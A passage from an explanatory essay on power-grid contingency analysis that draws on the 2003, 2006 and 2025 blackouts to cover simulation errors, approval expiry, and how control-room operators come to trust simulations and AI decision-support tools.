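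The Bundesnetzagentur calls the human-error account one-sided. The other German operators' software ran an N-1 analysis automatically, usually every 15 minutes. E.ON's control center had no such function. Its staff had to decide whether to run an analysis, choose which equipment to remove and what to test next, and work through the cases one at a time. People will skip a manual check like this when they feel confident, and 14 uneventful ship passages would make most people confident. E.ON was already preparing a new control center with automatic analysis.

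*Panne d'électricité du 4 novembre 2006* (2007), by the French regulator CRE, argues that the operators were not solely to blame because they followed E.ON's internal rules. UCTE, however, says those rules required dispatchers to check the N-1 criterion before opening the line. Both could be true if the rules required a check but accepted an experienced person's judgment as one. UCTE holds that the check must be a numerical simulation.

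### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of 2003 began with equipment failures after which the people responsible did not recalculate, not with a switching action that a gate could have stopped. MISO, the regional coordinator, had studied the day in advance and found that the region could operate safely. But several large operators had underestimated demand, and the local utility, FirstEnergy, had taken four or five capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, out of service around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody outside the company knew about the missing capacitor banks.

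At 13:31 a 597-megawatt generator near Cleveland tripped, removing a major source of reactive power. FirstEnergy did not run a contingency analysis to see what the next failure would do. Half an hour later a line in southern Ohio touched a tree and tripped. The line was outside MISO's territory, and MISO did not know it was out, so its state estimator had to fit live measurements to a network model that still included the line. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force attributes MISO's hours without a working estimator to this line outage and to human error. FirstEnergy's alarm system failed at about 14:14.

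The grid was still N-1 secure at 15:05. Investigators later tested more than 800 contingencies against its 15:05 state, including the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line, and found it could withstand any one of them. Within the minute, Harding-Chamberlin hit a tree and tripped. The 15:05 result no longer applied, and FirstEnergy again ran no contingency analysis. More lines failed over the next hour, and shortly after 16:00 the cascade spread across eight states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout affected an area with 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand.

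### The rules that followed

North American operators were already supposed to be ready for the next contingency within 30 minutes of the last one, but they faced no penalty for failing. The first recommendation of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. Bialek, an electrical engineer, recounts in *Why has it happened again?* that the Energy Act of 2005 then gave NERC the power to enforce its standards. Bialek sees the same weakness behind both blackouts: each company looked after its own area, and nobody saw the whole grid.

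After 2006, Bundesnetzagentur recommended that every German operator run an automatic N-1 analysis at least every 15 minutes and list the situations in which staff must run an extra one. UCTE called for mandatory regular analysis connected to the alarm system, and for rules on failures in neighboring grids. The 2017 European regulation sets the same 15-minute interval. With an analysis every 15 minutes, E.ON's software would have tested the new state by 21:54 at the latest, 16 minutes before the coupler closed.

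In addition to periodic checks, ERGEG wanted operators to run an N-1 analysis whenever they planned or made a change to the network's layout, and it interpreted the existing UCTE handbook as already requiring this. The handbook said only that operators should monitor the N-1 criterion "at any time", which left each company to decide what that meant.

### Why an approval should expire

E.ON made several mistakes, and a single rule would not have fixed them all. The company never tested whether its own grid could withstand a further failure during the rescheduled outage. The remedy for a missing check is to block switching until a result is recorded.

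E.ON did study the outage in October, and that study may well have been right for 1 a.m. on 5 November. But an approval is a judgment about f(x₀, a), where x₀ is the state that someone studied, and the switching happens in some later state x₁. Moving the outage by three hours kept the action a the same but changed the demand, the wind and the trades. It also removed the 509 megawatts of trading cuts that the operators had arranged to go with the outage.

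An approval should therefore apply to an action together with a time window, a network layout and any conditions attached to it, and should lapse when one of these changes. It should also lapse with time, because flows drift even when nobody changes the plan. A rough lifetime for an approval is

(limit − predicted value) / fastest plausible rate of change

At 21:41 the line to Wehrendorf was about 320 amperes below its tripping current. Later that evening the current rose by 160 amperes in two or three minutes. At that rate the margin would last about five minutes, even with no further equipment failure. PJM's rule that switching should finish within 30 minutes of final approval would have allowed too much time here. A time limit alone would not have helped in Ohio, where a result that was valid at 15:05 was out of date less than a minute later, so losing a line or a generator has to cancel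 the approval immediately.

The new check must also be at least as strict as the old one. E.ON's October approval formally required a new analysis just before switching. The power flow at 21:29 was current, but it omitted the essential test of whether the grid could withstand another failure. An AI agent faces the same risk if its command passes in a sandbox and then runs on a database that someone has changed in the meantime.

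Each expired approval requires another calculation and sometimes delays work that would have been safe. In 2006, a refusal would have left a ship waiting in a lock.

Closing the coupler needed a different safeguard, because nobody had studied it and there was no approval to go out of date. When a line is close to tripping, dispatchers may not have time to set up and run a simulation, and waiting is also dangerous. UCTE recommended preparing such remedies in advance and testing them regularly by simulation. ERGEG thought E.ON should have assessed its options when the first alarms arrived at 21:39, or at the planning stage. Either way, the dispatchers would have known that closing the coupler would make things worse, and they would still have had time to do something else.

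## When does a grid simulation give the wrong answer?

In 2006, E.ON's dispatchers skipped a calculation that would have shown the danger. Operators can also run every required calculation, find no problem and still have a blackout, because the simulated grid behaves differently from the real one. Some of these errors come from the calculation method, and others come from what engineers put into the model, such as the assumption that a power plant follows its rules perfectly.

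### What a static power flow leaves out

Standard contingency analysis ignores the seconds after a failure and assumes that the grid will reach the settled state it calculates.

Suppose a power plant sends 900 megawatts to a city over two identical lines. Each line carries P_max · sin δ, where P_max is 1,000 megawatts and δ is the phase angle between the two ends. With both lines in service, the angle is 27 degrees. If one line trips, a power-flow calculation finds a new solution at 64 degrees, and the contingency passes if the remaining line is rated above 900 megawatts.

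The real generator has to move from 27 degrees to 64. Just after the trip, the remaining line carries only 450 megawatts while the turbine delivers 900, and the surplus speeds the generator up. Once it overshoots 64 degrees, the line carries more than 900 megawatts, which slows the generator down. Past 116 degrees, the sine has fallen far enough that the surplus returns. If we ignore friction and automatic controls, the generator gains about twice as much energy on the way to 64 degrees as the line can absorb before 116. It therefore falls out of step with the grid and has to disconnect, whereas at 800 megawatts it would swing back and settle.

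Contingency analysis can also give the wrong answer because it compares its results with limits that engineers worked out earlier. Anderson and colleagues note that it can't calculate new limits as conditions change. In the example, the plant can safely send at most about 850 megawatts. P_max depends on the square of the voltage, so if the voltage at both ends were 5% lower than the engineers assumed, the true limit would be about 770 megawatts. Software that still used the 850 limit would approve a transfer of 820.

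The analysis also tends to leave out what happens after an overload. If a failure would push a line to 130% of its rating, the software reports an overload but usually leaves the line in the model. On the real grid, a relay may disconnect the line, and its flow then moves to lines that the software listed as within their ratings.

Automatic schemes cause a related error because many of them respond to how long a voltage stays low. For example, a scheme might disconnect a factory if the voltage stays below 90% of normal for half a second. If a fault drops the voltage to 85% for one second before it settles at 94%, the scheme disconnects the factory. The power flow calculates only the 94%, so the factory stays connected in the model.

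### Voltage-stability and transient-stability tools

Voltage-stability tools calculate how far the grid is from a point where no settled state exists. Take a line with a reactance of 0.1 that feeds a town with no generators of its own. If the voltage at the supply end is 1, the town draws only real power P, in units of 100 megawatts, and x is the reactance, then the town's voltage V satisfies

V⁴ − V² + (P·x)² = 0

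This equation has a solution only if P is at most 1/(2x), or 500 megawatts. At 400 megawatts the voltage is 0.89, and at 500 it is 0.71. Above 500, the line can't deliver the power at any voltage. The plot of voltage against power bends back on itself at that point, so engineers call it the "nose curve". The software raises the demand or transfer step by step until it reaches the tip of the curve, and the margin is the distance from the starting point to the tip.

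Operators also have a cruder check for long lines. Anderson and colleagues report a rule of thumb that the danger zone is around 500 megawatts over 500 miles of 500-kilovolt line, or 300 megawatts over 300 miles of 345-kilovolt line.

Transient-stability tools simulate the seconds after a failure in small time steps. They track each generator's speed, angle and controls, and can include relays with time delays. They would detect the generator that overshoots and the factory that disconnects. They can also rule out false alarms, where the static calculation predicts a problem that wouldn't occur.

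Control rooms use these dynamic tools much less. According to Anderson and colleagues, the tools are complex and often need high-performance computers. They also need accurate models of how equipment behaves over time. A static study requires a generator's output and voltage, but a dynamic study also requires data on how the generator's controls react within a fraction of a second, which usually comes from the plant's owner.

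### When the calculation finds no solution

Sometimes the software returns no result for a contingency. If the town in the example demanded 520 megawatts, the equation would have no solution, and in a real grid the voltage would collapse.

A typing mistake can look the same. If someone entered the line's reactance as 0.2, the model's maximum would fall to 250 megawatts. The simulation would then find no solution for a demand of 300 megawatts, though the real voltage would be a healthy 0.95. The Newton-Raphson method can also fail when a solution exists, for instance if its first guess is too far from that solution.

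The operator can't tell from the failure alone which of these has happened, so control rooms assume a possible collapse and call an engineer. The engineer can look for equipment whose modeled flow or voltage disagrees with the meters even before any failure, which would suggest bad data. If the collapse is real, operators must resolve the violation within 15 to 30 minutes, according to Anderson and colleagues.

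### The oscillations of August 1996

Dynamic simulations can be wrong too. On 10 August 1996, lines in the northwestern United States sagged into trees and tripped, and generators at a large hydroelectric plant then shut down. Power began to swing back and forth between the Northwest and California. The swings grew until the lines between the regions opened, and the western North American grid broke into four islands. About 7.5 million customers lost power.

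*Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) compares recordings of the outage with simulations. The simulated swings died away when the standard models were used, so an engineer who had tested the same sequence beforehand would have wrongly concluded that the grid was safe.

The three researchers then corrected the model until it reproduced the growing swings. They represented the controls of the long direct-current link to Southern California in more detail. They also corrected the modeling of thermal power plants, because the standard model had many of them raising their output when frequency fell, and in practice many did not. Finally, they changed how the model represented demand, which included electric motors that respond to a voltage dip differently from lamps or heaters. The regional reliability council afterward required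 owners to test their generators and base their models on the results.

These errors all made the simulated grid more stable than the real one, so an unsafe action could pass the test. This can easily happen when modelers assume that controls work as designed.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on a Monday, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, in some regions for as long as 16 hours, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the official investigation. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, convened 49 experts to find the causes. Their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the collapse Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage.

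On the evening before the blackout, a generator in Andalusia became unavailable. Another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, ran security assessments and concluded that no replacement was necessary for the rest of the day, as Gouverneur (2025) told a workshop on the panel's first findings, in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*. As a result, the number of large generators controlling voltage was the lowest of any day in 2025, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). Two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid EPRI, an American research institute, for the review.

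Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) says that the company made its daily calculations "always assuming" that generators comply with the rules. Several generators did not comply. The panel found that some large conventional generators reached their required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. Spanish rules imposed no economic penalty for falling short and didn't specify how fast a generator had to respond. The calculations may therefore have been correct for the grid described in the regulations, while the real grid had less voltage control.

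EPRI notes that the public reports don't give the network layout or generation plan that Red Eléctrica studied the day before, or describe the tools in its control room. This makes it hard to say more about the studies.

### How damping the oscillations raised the voltage

Power swings appeared twice in the half hour before the blackout, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Red Eléctrica followed a protocol agreed with its French counterpart. It switched on lines to connect the grid more tightly, reduced exports, and set the direct-current link to France to constant power, and the swings subsided.

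Voltage then rose, an effect that a power flow can calculate. A power line generates reactive power roughly in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. A 100-kilometer line at 400 kilovolts might generate 60 Mvar. With a reactance of 30 ohms, it absorbs about 188 Mvar when carrying 1,000 megawatts but only 30 Mvar when carrying 400, so it lowers the voltage when heavily loaded and raises it when lightly loaded. Reducing exports therefore raises voltage by reducing the load on the lines, and switching on more lines raises it by adding sources of reactive power and spreading the same flow across more lines.

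The swings had also pulled voltages down, so operators disconnected shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. When voltage recovered, operators had to reconnect the reactors by hand. By 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E. Red Eléctrica accepts in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that the measures tended to raise voltage, but says damping the swings had to come first. The company also asked for another gas-fired unit to help control voltage, which would have been ready at 14:00.

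Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, tried to measure the effect. On a reconstruction of the grid at 12:30, Rouco and colleagues simulated how much generation could disconnect before voltage ran away at a substation near Seville:

| Simulated case | Margin before overvoltage collapse |
|---|---|
| The grid as it was at 12:30 | 1,268 MW |
| The same grid with the line and reactor switching since noon reversed | 2,964 MW |
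| The generation plan of 30 April, with five gas-fired units running in Andalusia | 2,758 MW |

Iberdrola and Endesa also commissioned this work, and both own plants of the kind that Red Eléctrica blames. Reversing the switching would also have removed measures that damped the swings, so the second case isolates the effect of the switching but doesn't describe a safe alternative. Still, a loss of nearly 1,700 megawatts of margin is large, and its direction is consistent with the panel's findings and Red Eléctrica's own account. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research center UKERC, concludes that operators should check established procedures for unintended consequences as the grid changes.

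The protocol may also have suited only the second of the two oscillations, a familiar swing between distant parts of Europe. Red Eléctrica traced the first to a single solar plant in Badajoz, which probably had a fault in its controls, and that oscillation ended when the plant stabilized. EPRI warns that measures designed for natural oscillations may not work on one that a plant keeps driving.

### Twenty-seven seconds

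| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are all open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

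Solar and wind plants in Spain operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the real power they produced. When a plant disconnected, it also stopped absorbing reactive power. The plant near Granada had been absorbing 165 Mvar. Losing that absorption raised the voltage, which caused the next plant to disconnect.

An analysis that ran every five minutes could have finished one run before the first trip and started the next after the collapse. A human operator could not have acted in time either. The automatic defenses did react in time, but their designers had built them for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. They disconnected demand as intended, but Red Eléctrica points out that this also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage further.

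A static N-1 test at 12:30 would probably have missed the danger, even if it had included the loss of the plant near Granada. After the plant actually tripped, the voltage at that substation rose from about 418 kilovolts to 424, still below Spain's upper limit of 435. On Rouco's figures, losing 355 megawatts would still have left a margin of about 900. The grid would have passed the test because a static study leaves the plants in Badajoz connected.

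The voltage limit was part of the problem. Elsewhere in Europe, operators keep the 400-kilovolt grid below 420 kilovolts. Spain allowed 435, but its rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Power Magazine reports that the panel found some protection settings below those levels. In terms of the simulation gate, the safe set extended to the voltage at which equipment disconnects, and in some places past it.

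Transformers made the local voltage harder to predict. Many solar plants connect through a transformer that steps 400 kilovolts down to 220 and adjusts its ratio by moving a tap to keep the lower side steady. Suppose the lower side is at 235 kilovolts and the upper side is at 395. If the upper side climbs to 418 before the tap moves, the lower side reaches about 249, above Spain's limit of 245 for that part of the grid. EPRI says that tap changers typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before their first move and that voltage sometimes rose by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds. A study that calculates only the voltages after the tap has finished moving could show both sides within limits.

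### Was it beyond N-1?

On the day the final report came out, Red Eléctrica (2026) denied that it had failed. The company said that the report attributed no cause of the blackout to its conduct and recorded that all its analyses had met the required security criteria. It added that N-1 protects against one failure, whereas at least nine incorrect disconnections had created an "N-9". In its own report of June 2025, the company had counted up to N-12.

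The company's argument about the generators has merit. Operators can't plan for every plant to break its rules at once, and the panel found that plants had disconnected too early. According to Red Eléctrica, simulations by panel members from outside the company showed that the blackout would not have happened if certain conventional generators had absorbed more reactive power. Power Magazine reports that larger reactive reserves could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with Europe's.

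But the nine failures had a common cause, the rising voltage, and each made the next more likely. Nine independent failures within half a minute would be almost impossible. These should be counted as one event, which the model had no way to represent. Rouco also cites Spanish rules that require the grid to withstand the loss of 3,000 megawatts of generation after a short circuit, which is more than the plants in the table produced.

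The claim that the report clears Red Eléctrica has even less support. ENTSO-E states that the panel did not set out to assign responsibility. The causes listed in the report include the manually operated reactors and the narrow voltage margin, neither of which is on the company's list of main causes.

### What the panel could not reconstruct

The panel took 11 months and produced a 472-page report but could not explain every disconnection. Some plant owners had no fault recordings, and clocks at different sites were not synchronized closely enough to put all the events in order, according to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026). Gouverneur describes significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution companies and generators.

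Rooftop solar was another gap, because neither the transmission operator nor the local network companies could monitor most systems under one megawatt. In the minute before the first large trip, Red Eléctrica saw an unexplained rise in demand of about 434 megawatts. It attributed about 117 megawatts to a few larger local plants that had reduced their output, and the rest to small installations it could not observe. To the operator, a solar roof disconnecting looks the same as a household turning on an oven, but a model has to treat them differently because only the solar roof shuts down in response to high voltage.

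The panel's recommendations include sharing dynamic models across continental Europe and adopting a standard procedure for saving a common snapshot of the grid immediately after a major event, according to Power Magazine. Investigators could then replay the event from an agreed starting point. Rouco's group had to assemble its starting point from data held by the utilities.

### Inverters and data centers

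Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through electronic devices called inverters. An inverter's response to a fault depends on its software settings, whereas a conventional generator's first response depends largely on its spinning mass and magnetic field. Two plants with the same inverter hardware can therefore behave quite differently, and a model that uses the manufacturer's default settings may predict the wrong response for both.

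In May 2025 NERC issued its highest level of alert about these plants. It counted roughly 15,000 megawatts of unexpected generation losses in major disturbances since 2016. Planning studies had not predicted the events, and NERC could not reproduce them with the models the plants' owners had supplied.

Data centers create a similar problem on the demand side. A January 2025 NERC incident review describes a July 2024 fault on a 230-kilovolt line, after which the eastern North American grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, mostly from data centers. Repeated attempts to reconnect the line caused six voltage dips in less than a minute and a half. The data centers' backup power systems counted the dips, and many were set to disconnect from the grid after three within a minute and stay off until someone reconnected them by hand.

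No utility had disconnected the data centers, and the sudden drop in demand left the grid with too much generation and rising voltage. A contingency study that removed the line but assumed the data centers would keep drawing power from the grid would have overestimated demand by 1,500 megawatts. An accurate model would need the backup systems' counting rule, which is a setting inside a customer's building.

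### Checking a model against recorded events

Engineers can test the model of a single plant by playback. They take the voltage and frequency recorded at the plant's connection to the grid during a real disturbance, feed both into the model, and compare the simulated output with what the plant produced. If the recording shows real power falling by 200 megawatts and the simulated output stays constant, the model is wrong. The test doesn't require a model of the rest of the grid because the recording takes its place.

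Testing a model of the whole grid is harder. Engineers start from a snapshot of the grid just before a real event, simulate the same failures in the same order, and compare the resulting voltages, flows and frequency with recordings from many places. NERC's standards require planners to compare their models with actual grid behavior at least once every 24 months. A close match is good evidence that the model is accurate, but not proof, because the model has thousands of adjustable values and errors can cancel each other out. Engineers who correct a model using one event should therefore check that it also reproduces a different one.

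Smaller disturbances can reveal the same model errors as a blackout, with less harm. The panel recommends that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation. Spain had several before the blackout. On 22 April, six days earlier, voltages in the southwest rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes, and EPRI reports that equipment connected to the grid disconnected. On 28 April, the day of the blackout, two railway transformers near Zaragoza tripped soon after 11:00, while the transmission voltage was within its limits. This was nearly an hour and a half before the trip near Granada, and Red Eléctrica later called it a prelude to what happened elsewhere.

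## When do control-room operators trust the simulation?

Operators have to decide whether to believe a simulation before they know whether it is right. They mostly judge it against their own experience, and they are more likely to use it when they know the tool and it gives results quickly. These habits are sensible, but they give little protection when the simulation misses a real problem.

### Experience first, then the computer

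Gary Klein developed the recognition-primed decision model to describe how firefighters decide under pressure. In this model, an experienced person recognizes a situation as similar to earlier ones and thinks of one plausible action, rather than listing and comparing options. They imagine carrying out that action, and if they foresee a problem, they think of another.

*Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, by Greitzer and Podmore, adapts Klein's model to grid operators. Anderson and colleagues describe the resulting cycle, in which the operator picks up cues from displays and alarms, fits them into a story about what is happening, tests the story, and prepares a series of actions. The main change from Klein's version is that operators test the story with computer simulations as well as their imagination.

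Operators usually estimate the outcome themselves before checking the simulation. When two parallel lines are each at 70% of their limits, for example, the operator estimates in their head that losing one would overload the other by 40%, then checks the contingency display, which shows 34.8%. Either figure calls for a remedy, so the display confirms the operator's view that one is needed.

The computed figure implies that about 93% of the lost line's flow moves to its neighbor. If each line were loaded to 51%, the operator's mental sum would give 102% and the computer would give about 98%. The mental sum is therefore slightly too cautious here, but the difference matters only near the limit.

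Other shortcuts are less safe. Anderson and colleagues say that experienced operators can usually tell the direction of an effect, such as a capacitor raising the voltage, but may find its size very hard to estimate when the grid is in an unusual condition. E.ON's dispatchers got even the direction wrong when they closed the bus coupler in 2006. They relied on recognition-primed decision making and skipped the simulation, which a gate would have run whether or not they had doubts.

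### How operators differ from engineers

Operators in the United States generally come from field work, according to Anderson and colleagues. Many worked on line or substation crews, or ran reactors and power systems on navy submarines and aircraft carriers. The engineers who build and study grid models often have advanced degrees.

Operators are skeptical of new tools that engineers appreciate, and demand "extreme consistency, availability, reliability, accuracy". They rely on past experience, written procedures and conversations with other people, while engineers base decisions on precise numerical results. An engineer's model treats all components with the same rating as identical, but an operator may know each one by its sound, vibration and temperature, or by how hard its crank handle is to turn.

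Many people will not fit these generalizations, but the demand for availability is easy to defend. MISO's state estimator was not working for much of the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, and an operator who depended on a tool like that would lose it just when they needed it.

### Two displays tested on seven operators

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), the US government laboratory that published the comparison of operators and engineers, also tested whether better displays lead to better decisions. For *Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC* (2009), Greitzer, Dauenhauer and colleagues recruited seven professionals from three utilities in Washington State, who each worked alone on a simulated grid.

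The researchers ran two experiments with the same seven people, giving only some of them a new display each time. In the first experiment, the display showed contingency results on a map, while the comparison group had the usual table. In the second, the display helped operators detect bad measurements from the field. Two experts then studied recordings and rated how well each person recognized the situation, found the relevant cues, explained the problem and chose actions.

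| | Contingency map | Bad-data display |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratings of people with the display, compared with those without | Lower in all four areas | Higher in all four areas |
| p-values for recognizing the situation (first rater, second rater) | 0.10, 0.72 | 0.08, 0.35 |
| p-values for overall performance (first rater, second rater) | 0.17, 1.00 | 0.19, 0.35 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the display had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. With only seven people, an exact version of the test used here could never produce a p-value below 0.057, however the researchers divided them. The lack of a significant result is therefore very weak evidence about whether either display works.

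The map may have done badly because participants had little training with it, and some had never used contingency analysis. Greitzer and colleagues note that many transmission operators, especially smaller ones, didn't use contingency-analysis software in 2009, although vendors had sold it for more than 20 years. The bad-data display may have benefited from coming second, when participants were more used to trying new tools.

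Two participants' decisions are more informative than the averages. The scenario began with a pair of lines out of service. The most harmful next failure was the loss of another pair, which would load one of the remaining lines to 170% of its rating. Participant 6, who had the map, identified this failure and moved generation to prepare for it. But the change would still have left that line at about 150% of its rating after the failure, and it would have pushed another line to about 130%.

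Participant 5 had only the table, closed it after a few seconds, and later said, "It was hard because you don't know what it means." Worried instead about losing one large generator, they started two power plants and disconnected some customers. This produced the most secure grid of any participant, although they later thought that disconnecting customers had probably been premature. Participant 5 also already knew this training grid, an advantage the map could not make up for.

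Participant 6 understood the warning but needed to test the remedy against other failures. Greitzer and colleagues recommend contingency analysis that responds in seconds, so an operator can guess how much generation to move, rerun the analysis and adjust the guess. A run that takes several minutes is too slow for this.

PNNL's later accounts of this work are more favorable, though PNNL also developed the map software. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2011) report in *Contingency Visualization for Real-Time Decision Support in Grid Operation* that operators in a training class compared displays and that the results supported the new approach. PNNL's *Graphical Contingency Analysis* describes the map software as ready for adoption.

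### Have machine-learning tools reached the control room?

In 2024, Anderson and colleagues found that few if any machine-learning tools for contingency analysis were in use, because the grid's layout keeps changing. A neural network trained only on data from when three parallel lines were in service could underestimate the effect of losing one line when another was already out. Engineers can add more cases to the training data, but the number of possible layouts grows very quickly.

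Distrust is another obstacle. In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tested an early prototype that used a neural network to recommend remedies for contingency violations. The one participant, a research engineer with control-room experience, worked through six scenarios with and without the tool. The participant often disregarded the recommendations and was slightly faster without them, though the difference was not statistically significant.

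The prototype identified locations by bus number, while operators know substations by name. Its advice also departed from normal practice, and the participant had not seen enough of it to judge its reliability. One person can't represent operators in general, but these reasons for distrust are believable. They came from an engineer with a doctorate, who might be expected to like new tools.

At least one transmission control room has since started using AI-based advice. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, uses the GridOptions tool to find ways to prevent overloads in the next 24 hours. The tool searches for a varied set of plans and shows the evidence for and against each. The control-room operator looks at the expected overloads, compares the plans, checks the flows on individual lines and decides what to do.

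In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. None failed any of the 11 tasks, although some needed help. Three of the eight rated its usability, giving it an average of 91.7 out of 100. All eight rated their trust in AI tools, averaging 69.2, and as a group they were neutral about relying on AI.

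Two of the five researchers, including Viebahn, work at TenneT. A larger limitation is that the tool never gave poor advice during the test. The test therefore shows that operators can use GridOptions and like it, but not whether they would notice a bad recommendation.

The tool also doesn't clearly contradict the 2024 finding, because its developers describe an optimization method that searches for plans, not a network trained to predict what happens after a failure. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) say that the tool still gives only one-way assistance, and they propose a version in which the operator could hold part of a plan fixed and ask the tool to recalculate the rest.

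Other recent projects are further from contingency analysis, or at an earlier stage:

- California's grid operator has a system of several AI agents in daily use for managing outages, according to OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a software vendor's account of a panel discussion.
- Fraunhofer, a German research organization, presented an assistant called GridCompanion in April 2026. VDE (2026) reports that it helps control-room staff with analysis and does not intervene in grid operations.
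- *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes software that lets AI agents run grid simulations. It presents this as a first step and lists reliability and trust among the open problems.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, lists current and potential uses of AI. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls AI decision support in transmission control rooms "still in its infancy" and recommends introducing it gradually.

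Security rules also slow adoption. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from a US energy laboratory, states that NERC's rules do not currently allow cloud services. NLR therefore wants a language model that can run on a utility's own computers, even a laptop. Many of the strongest models are available only as cloud services, so an operator who trusted one might still be unable to use it.

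The 2024 finding therefore needs only a small update. AI tools now help some operators find plans or manage outages, but none of these projects claims to have replaced the physics-based calculation of what happens after a failure.

### Ignored warnings and false all-clears

Operators can trust a simulation too little or too much. After many false warnings, they may ignore a correct one, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They may also show automation bias, accepting a computer's answer without enough checking, for instance when it wrongly finds no problem.

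Daily experience may encourage operators to distrust warnings and to trust all-clears too much. Suppose operators submit 1,000 switching requests, of which 10 are dangerous. The software detects 99% of the dangerous ones but also flags 5% of the safe ones, so it produces about 10 correct warnings and 50 false ones. Operators will soon notice that five out of six warnings are wrong. A wrong all-clear occurs only once in about 10,000 requests, so an operator might never see one and come to trust every all-clear.

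Contingency warnings are also hard to check from experience. A warning that one line would overload if a second line failed can be correct even if the second line stays in service, but it may feel like another false alarm to the operator. Similarly, E.ON's 14 uneventful ship passages didn't prove that the grid would have survived a failure during each one.

Evidence from control rooms on the cry-wolf effect is weak, and neither of the two cases here shows that false warnings made someone dismiss a true one. E.ON's dispatchers did not act on their alarms in 2006, but they were relying on a company rule that allowed temporary overloads, and the investigations did not blame earlier false alarms. The engineer in the neural-network trial ignored much of the advice, but some of it conflicted with operating procedures, so ignoring it may have been right.

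There is better evidence that people accept a false all-clear, although it comes from single events. When FirstEnergy's alarm system failed in Ohio in 2003, the utility's operators didn't know, and for more than an hour they took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was normal. This is strong evidence that the mistake can happen and have serious consequences. It doesn't show how often operators would accept a wrong simulation result, which they might examine more carefully than an alarm screen with no alarms.

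Spain's 2025 blackout is harder to classify as automation bias, which means trusting a result more than the evidence justifies. Based on its security assessments that morning, Red Eléctrica decided not to replace an unavailable generator. If those assessments were too optimistic, the fault may have been in the model rather than in the operators' trust in it, since they had no obvious reason to doubt the results.

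PNNL has also run simulations in which operators dealt with compromised data. *Tri-Cities lab believes its pilot-like mock scenarios could help avoid blackouts* (Spokane Journal of Business) reports that their responses "varied significantly" and that the researchers recommended more rigorous training. This suggests some operators handled bad data better than others, but the article doesn't include how often they accepted wrong results.

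### Earning trust from real events

*Trustworthy AI* (2025) draws on observations and interviews with controllers, trainees and instructors in British air traffic control. It found that people adjust their trust to the local situation, using experience they have built up and shared with colleagues, rather than settling on a fixed yes or no. Similarly, a grid operator might reasonably trust a tool for overloads in one region but not for voltage problems in another.

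Each time a line trips, control-room staff can compare the measured flows with what the last contingency run predicted for that trip, and keep a record of the results. If the software predicted that a neighboring line would load to 135% of its rating and the meters showed 133%, operators would have a good reason to trust it in similar conditions.

Comparing the software's predictions with real failures is most useful when the software had classed the failure as harmless. If such a failure causes an overload, staff learn that the software missed a danger, an error that ordinary work almost never reveals. But most of the thousands of listed contingencies will never happen, so their predictions can't be checked this way, and a good record on calm days is weaker evidence of how the software will perform when the grid is heavily loaded.

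After their trial, Wenskovitch and colleagues concluded that making a system easier to understand may not be enough to build trust, and that developers should consider improving its performance too.

### Showing the data and the reasons

Operators also need to know whether today's result is based on good data. *Real-time Assessments* (Calhoun and Thiry, 2021) summarizes a review of practice at nine participating organizations, conducted by staff from FERC, the US federal energy regulator, with NERC and its regional bodies. The reviewers called for procedures and metrics that let operators measure how inaccurate data affects their analysis, and for the use of redundant data to check data quality.

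Calhoun and Thiry also ask how control rooms identify stale data, how they tell a data problem from a model problem, and when they stop relying on the state estimator. Control rooms need to answer these questions in advance. If a meter has been sending the same value for ten minutes, it is far more useful to flag this next to the result than to discover it after the line trips.

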